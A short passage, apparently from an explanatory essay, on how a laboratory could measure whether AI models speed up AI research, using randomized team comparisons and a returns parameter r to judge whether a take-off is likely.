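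A laboratory could measure the most uncertain link directly by randomly assigning research teams either its newest model or the previous one, giving them the same number of chips, and comparing their progress on real training problems. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback would be strong enough if a gain of more than about 15% per index point were repeated over several generations. The laboratory would also need to test the resulting models on tasks unlike those the researchers had been optimising for, in case only a narrow set of abilities had improved.

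The same records could count against a take-off. Claude might come to lead nearly all of Anthropic's research. If each halving of the computing power needed still took longer than the last on a constant budget, *r* would be below 1 for the research AI was doing.
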